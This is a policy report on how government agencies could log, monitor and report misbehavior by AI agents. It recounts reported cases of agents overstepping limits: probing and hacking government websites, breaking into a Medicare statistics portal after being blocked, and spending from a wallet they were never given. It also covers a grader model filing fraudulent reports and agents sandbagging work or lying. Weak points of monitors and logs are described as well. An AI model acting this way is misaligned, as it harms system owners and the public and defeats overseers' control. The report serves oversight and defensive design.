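The agent should not write its own log. The ordinary software that carries out its tool calls can write one entry before each call and another with the result, sending each entry immediately to a separate system. The agent's account needs no access to that system. An agent that took over its own machine could still stop new entries from arriving, so a gap in the log should set off an alarm.

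Each entry can include a checksum of the previous entry so that changes are detectable. Altering an old entry breaks every later link in the chain. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the agency should regularly copy the latest checksum to a system that other people run, such as the inspector general's. M-26-14 requires regular checks of this general kind only at Level 3, which agencies don't have to reach until July 2027.

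The log should record an agent's account of its own work as a claim to be checked against other entries. If the agent reports that it checked a bank statement, the evidence is the entry that shows it opening the file. CISA takes the same approach to AI tools that analyze logs. Zorz reports that CISA treats their output as derived data and wants agencies to preserve the link to the original record, so that people can review and challenge the result.

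Checksums can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, and agents may find channels that nobody planned to log, as OpenAI's did with directory names. To catch these gaps, an agency can compare the agent's log with the ordinary logs of the systems the agent uses. If the case system shows that the agent's account opened 41 files and the agent's log lists 40, someone has to investigate the unlisted file. This works only if the agent has its own account, because otherwise the caseworker could have opened the extra file herself.

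## Detecting and reporting misbehavior

Logs are of little use until someone reads them, and a benefits agency whose AI agents take 10,000 actions a day can't read every entry. It therefore needs *misbehavior monitoring*, which means watching an agent's actions for conduct that its user did not ask for or that breaks its instructions. The agency also needs to know whom to tell when it finds misbehavior.

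### Four causes of the same act

Suppose an AI agent is checking a claimant's income and copies part of her brother's psychiatric report into her case file. The table lists four possible causes. The harm to the brother is the same in each case, but ordinary security tools are much better at catching some causes than others.

| Cause | What happened | What ordinary security tools would notice |
|---|---|---|
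| A user's misuse | The caseworker was curious about the brother and told the agent to look | Her interest in a file outside her caseload |
| An outsider's planted instructions | A hidden line in a letter told the agent to copy the report | The hidden line, if a filter recognizes it |
| Plain error | The agent confused two people at the same address | Probably nothing |
| A goal nobody set | The permission software blocked the file, and the agent found another way in because the report might mention income | The blocked request, but perhaps not the detour |

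The agency has to know the cause before it can respond well. It would discipline a caseworker who was snooping, search other cases for the same hidden line if one misled the agent, or fix how the agent matches names and addresses if it matched them wrongly. If the agent deliberately worked around a block, the agency should tell the vendor and restrict that model everywhere, because every copy may do the same.

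Conventional security tools mainly detect outsiders breaking in and people taking data out. They can do this well, as when automated warnings flagged the acting CISA director's uploads to ChatGPT. But an AI agent that makes an error, or pursues something nobody asked for, is usually working through an authorized account with authorized tools, so conventional tools may miss it.

Federal insider-threat programs have a similar gap. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) points out that most of their rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so the programs may not cover AI models. It recommends testing each model in the setting where an agency will use it, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance what conduct will lead the agency to revoke its access.

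These recommendations are sensible, but the memo goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Its examples of blackmail and sabotage come from research settings, and it concedes that models may not behave that way in real use. An agency can also record every step a model takes or give it the same case a hundred times, neither of which it can do with an employee.

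### Agents that reached government websites

The main evidence from 2026 concerns agents that OpenAI was running itself, outside any agency. On September 25, the company disclosed that its agents had taken publicly available information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and from the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, reached nonpublic SEC data or changed anything. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* that the agents were active during OpenAI's testing.

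The attempt on the Education Department was more serious. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a department website and tried a rudimentary hack, which failed. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the episode from a public web archive in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. Nobody seems to have asked the agents to hack anything. They had apparently been given a harmless research question about which of four states had the most school counselors relative to students who reported race-related harassment.

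The same researchers found aggressive probing that fell short of hacking. The targets included sites run by the White House, the Justice Department and several states. The researchers also found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada, but they don't confidently attribute those to OpenAI. None of this data shows agents obtaining information that wasn't already public. The Education Department said it had seen no effect on its services.

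*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by mid-October. In one, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. It had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but continued. In another, on June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI offered Sol to federal agencies two weeks later and discovered the payment in September.

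Two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, have said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems.

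None of these agents was working for a government agency. The memo by Pistillo and colleagues gives no example from inside one, and would have been stronger with one. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI learned of most of its own incidents months late, and few agencies are likely to monitor their agents as closely as OpenAI does. The test conditions also differed from ordinary use, since OpenAI's internal agents often ran without the safeguards in its public products. But the pattern is relevant to agencies because the tasks were ordinary. An agent that looks up statistics for a policy office could meet the same kind of block.

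### The Medicare portal

The clearest intrusion into a government system happened in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get nonpublic data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and nonpublic files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

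OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, using an address for tips from the public. The agency's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

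Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the break-in (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). That is fair, but most of the delay came before the company knew there was anything to report. Of the 92 days between the break-in and the call to Albanese's office, up to 54 passed before OpenAI documented the incident in August, another 29 before it emailed the Australian government, and the last nine within the government. Nothing in the tabled timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion itself.

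Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. The government set up a taskforce and ordered the rapid review that recommended seeking more leverage over AI companies. It also plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Services Australia could make one cheap improvement sooner by having someone check the tip-off inbox at night and on weekends.

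### An agent that quietly does less

An agent that deliberately did poor work and didn't disclose it might leave no trace, whereas an intrusion leaves traces on a server. Pistillo and colleagues report that models in research settings have tried to sabotage tasks and have lied about their own actions.

An agency could face a similar problem if it asked an AI agent to help test its own surveillance software, or to deny claims under a rule the model had been trained to treat as unfair. The log would show only permitted actions, but the work would be poor.

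Monitoring single runs is unlikely to reveal whether an agent is deliberately doing poor work, because hard tasks produce poor work anyway. An agency has to compare many similar tasks. Suppose an agent made mistakes in 10% of ordinary claims but in 16% of those under a disputed rule. The agency would have to check roughly 490 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, and the two kinds would have to be equally difficult. That is feasible for an office that processes thousands of similar claims, but not for one that uses an agent for occasional reports.

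The agency can also tell the agent that it may decline a task as long as it says so. A refusal is inconvenient, but the agency can then give the work to someone else.

### How a monitor scores a run

A monitor is usually software that includes at least one other AI model. It receives the agent's instructions and a record of the agent's actions, and estimates how likely it is that something has gone wrong and how serious it would be.

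OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of detection. The bottom layer consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works. The layers above it are a model that reviews the agent's conduct, automated investigations and, finally, people. In general, checks that need little compute or labor apply to everything, and more demanding ones apply only to the few runs that look suspicious.

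For the benefits agent, a monitor might work like this:

1. The agent opens the claimant's file. This fits the instruction, so the monitor gives the run a score of 2 out of 100.
2. The agent requests the brother's file, and the permission software blocks it. The score rises to 40, enough for a more capable model to read the whole run.
3. The agent finds the psychiatric report through a shared search index. The score rises to 90, and software pauses the agent and alerts the security officer on duty.
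4. The officer reads the run, removes the passage from the claimant's file and decides whether other agents that use the same model should stop too.

The scores are invented, but the agency would have to make the same choices about thresholds. A threshold of 40 would pause many agents that had made one harmless wrong request, and a threshold of 95 would have missed this agent.

Vendors have begun to sell such monitoring with their models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the company's system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop a conversation and alert the customer, but it works after the fact, so the agent may already have finished the action, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. The guide tells customers to keep requiring human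 approval for consequential actions.

This protection depends on technical choices that an agency's authorizing official may never hear about. OpenAI doesn't cover requests made through its older Chat Completions interface, and some requests through the newer interface can trigger alerts but not an automatic stop. A customer must also set up a connection to receive alerts. If an agency has chosen not to let OpenAI retain its data, an alert may arrive without a reason. Agencies have good reasons to limit retention, but those that do must use their own logs to find the explanation.

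A monitoring model can misbehave too. Forlini writes that on October 6, a model OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. An agency should therefore check any model it uses to monitor another. It can test the monitor the same way it tests its human reviewers, by planting a few harmless violations each week.

### Nine real alarms out of 1,009

Monitoring is also difficult because harmful runs are rare. Suppose an agency's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. If its monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, it will flag about 9 harmful runs and 1,000 harmless ones.

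- It catches 9 of the 10 harmful runs (90% of 10).
- It also flags about 1,000 harmless ones (1% of 99,990).
- Staff therefore receive about 1,009 alarms, of which 9, or fewer than 1 in 100, are real.

Checking the alarms at ten minutes each would take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Their attention would probably fade, as it does with approval requests.

Cutting false alarms helps far more than raising the detection rate. A perfect monitor with the same number of false alarms would add only one real alarm. If a second check kept 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 18 alarms would remain, 8 of them real. Staff could read all 18 in three hours. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both use models from the same vendor.

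An agency can also focus monitoring on the riskiest runs. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 runs included a blocked request, and those 2,000 contained 8 of the 10 harmful runs. Monitoring only these would produce about 27 alarms, around 7 of them real. It would miss the other two harmful runs, so the agency should still sample from the rest. Tight permissions therefore help with detection as well as prevention, because an agent with narrow access will hit a block before it can go far beyond its task.

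Real monitors can have far fewer false alarms than the one in this example. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is at most about one alert in 20,000 runs. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mainly in customized or local setups. Government systems are often customized or local, so an agency shouldn't assume its coverage would be as good.

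A monitor that raises few alerts may also be missing misbehavior or watching the wrong place. OpenAI found many of its 2026 incidents in training and evaluation runs, and it extended monitoring to all of that traffic only in response to those incidents. In October, outside testers reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents.

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, before the worst of the Hugging Face break-in, and the company let the evaluations continue both times. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, Axios reports. An agency should decide in advance which alarms pause an agent automatically. For the other alarms, it should name someone on each shift who can stop the agent without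 asking permission.

### Who should do the watching

The vendor, the agency and an independent third party could each monitor an agency's agents. The table compares them.

| | Vendor | Agency | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's internals and the traffic on its own servers, but not the agency's files or permissions | Its own files, permissions and logs, but not a closed model's internals | Whatever the others share, plus public evidence |
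| Expertise | Knows the model best | Knows the work best, but has few AI specialists | Can be high, but specialists are scarce |
| Conflict of interest | A finding may hurt sales | A finding may embarrass the program | Low, unless the vendor pays |
| Classified use | Can't see isolated systems without cleared staff and the agency's help | Can monitor with cleared staff | Needs clearances and an invitation |

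The vendor is the natural choice for the first layer of monitoring because it can run activation probes, which require access to the model's internals, and can spot patterns across hundreds of customers. But it can't tell whether a caseworker was authorized to open a particular file.

Vendors do not always promptly publish what they find. In early September 2026, researchers reported about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German software wiki. The company acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of the Hugging Face failures. The letter doesn't establish that the reports are true, but an agency can guard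 against such restrictions by writing a right to independent testing into its contract.

Third parties are better suited to testing models than to monitoring them continuously. Cable and colleagues found the attempt on the Education Department without any special access, and an evaluator with access from the vendor can find much more. But an outside firm that monitored every run would need a copy of the agency's most sensitive data, which would give intruders another target.

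The agency should be responsible for detecting misbehavior by the models it uses. It can let the vendor's monitor screen ordinary traffic, combine those alerts with its own logs, and hire an outside tester once or twice a year to test both the monitor and the logs with planted misbehavior. On an air-gapped network, where the vendor can't see the traffic, the agency will have to run the monitor as well. A small agency can't do this alone, but it could share a monitoring team with other agencies, as GSA already lets agencies share a chat platform.

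### Who must be told, and how soon

Current rules mostly cover security incidents, whether or not an agent caused them. The table shows the main duties in the United States and Australia.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal security law and CISA's guidelines | Civilian agencies | CISA, and Congress if the incident is major | One hour for CISA, seven days for Congress |
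| FedRAMP's 2026 rules | Vendors of certified services | Agencies that use the service | 15 minutes to one business day |
| GSA's AI clause | Contractors | The government | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Australia's Information Security Manual | Agencies | Australian Signals Directorate | As soon as possible |
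| Australia's Privacy Act | Agencies and larger companies | The privacy regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Operators of critical infrastructure | Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours for a significant impact, otherwise 72 hours |

Nearly all of these deadlines start when someone identifies the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. If nobody is monitoring the agent, a one-hour deadline may not start until three months after the incident.

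The rules are also written for cases where the victim or its supplier makes the report. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the intruder, and none of the rules in the table clearly required it to tell Services Australia. California's law applies to developers, but most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a break-in to a statistics portal probably doesn't qualify. Australia's planned legislation is an obvious place to require developers to tell the owner of any system that their agents enter without permission. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would be reasonable, since the owner may have a vulnerability to fix. In the Medicare case, that deadline would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks.

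If an agency's own AI agent copies a person's psychiatric report into the wrong file, the agency may have a privacy breach to report under its existing rules. If the agent tries to do this and fails, or does poor work on purpose, the agency probably doesn't have to tell anyone.

### Misbehavior that caused no breach

OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but the wiki posts as a research finding, and no general standard required it to do otherwise. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds the same gap in the European Union's code for AI developers, under which companies send their reports to authorities, not to the public. On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. The scheme is welcome, but because it is voluntary,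 OpenAI can narrow or drop it when the reports become inconvenient.

The argument for making such reports compulsory is that they give early warning. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from *hazards*, which could plausibly do so, as in its *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). Aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades because near misses are more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The argument is stronger for AI because hundreds of agencies may run identical copies of one model. If an agent at the benefits agency gets around a block, the tax agency's agent might soon do the same.

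The 2026 events partly support a duty to report. OpenAI's agents first breached the company's internet boundary on May 26, according to the Office of Representative Casar. A report within 72 hours would have given Services Australia three weeks' warning that such agents were operating outside that boundary. But a reporting duty alone would have changed nothing if OpenAI had not recognized the breach at the time. Companies also need a duty to monitor, because otherwise a reporting duty gives them a reason not to look for breaches.

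That incentive is also the best argument against the duty. A vendor that monitors carefully will have more to report than a careless one, and may look worse to buyers and lawyers. Also, if every alarm had to be reported, the agency with 1,009 alarms would send out 1,000 useless reports, and the body that received them would soon stop reading them. Detailed accounts of how an agent evaded a control could also help attackers, or end up in the training data of later models.

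A narrow reporting duty would avoid most of these problems. Agencies and vendors could report misbehavior only when a person has confirmed that the model got past an access control, tampered with logs or monitoring, or gave a false account of work that affected someone's rights. One blocked request for the brother's file would stay in the log. If the model got the file another way, a report would go to a central body within 72 hours, even if the agency deleted the passage before anyone read it. The reports could stay confidential at first, with limits on their use in lawsuits, as long as the central body warned other agencies that use the same model and later published a summary.

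In the United States, CISA could receive the reports, since agencies already report security incidents to it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could try to reproduce the behavior. Neither would need a new law to accept voluntary reports from agencies. An agency could start even sooner by writing the same three categories into its next contract, so that the vendor has to tell the agency when the model misbehaves for another customer.
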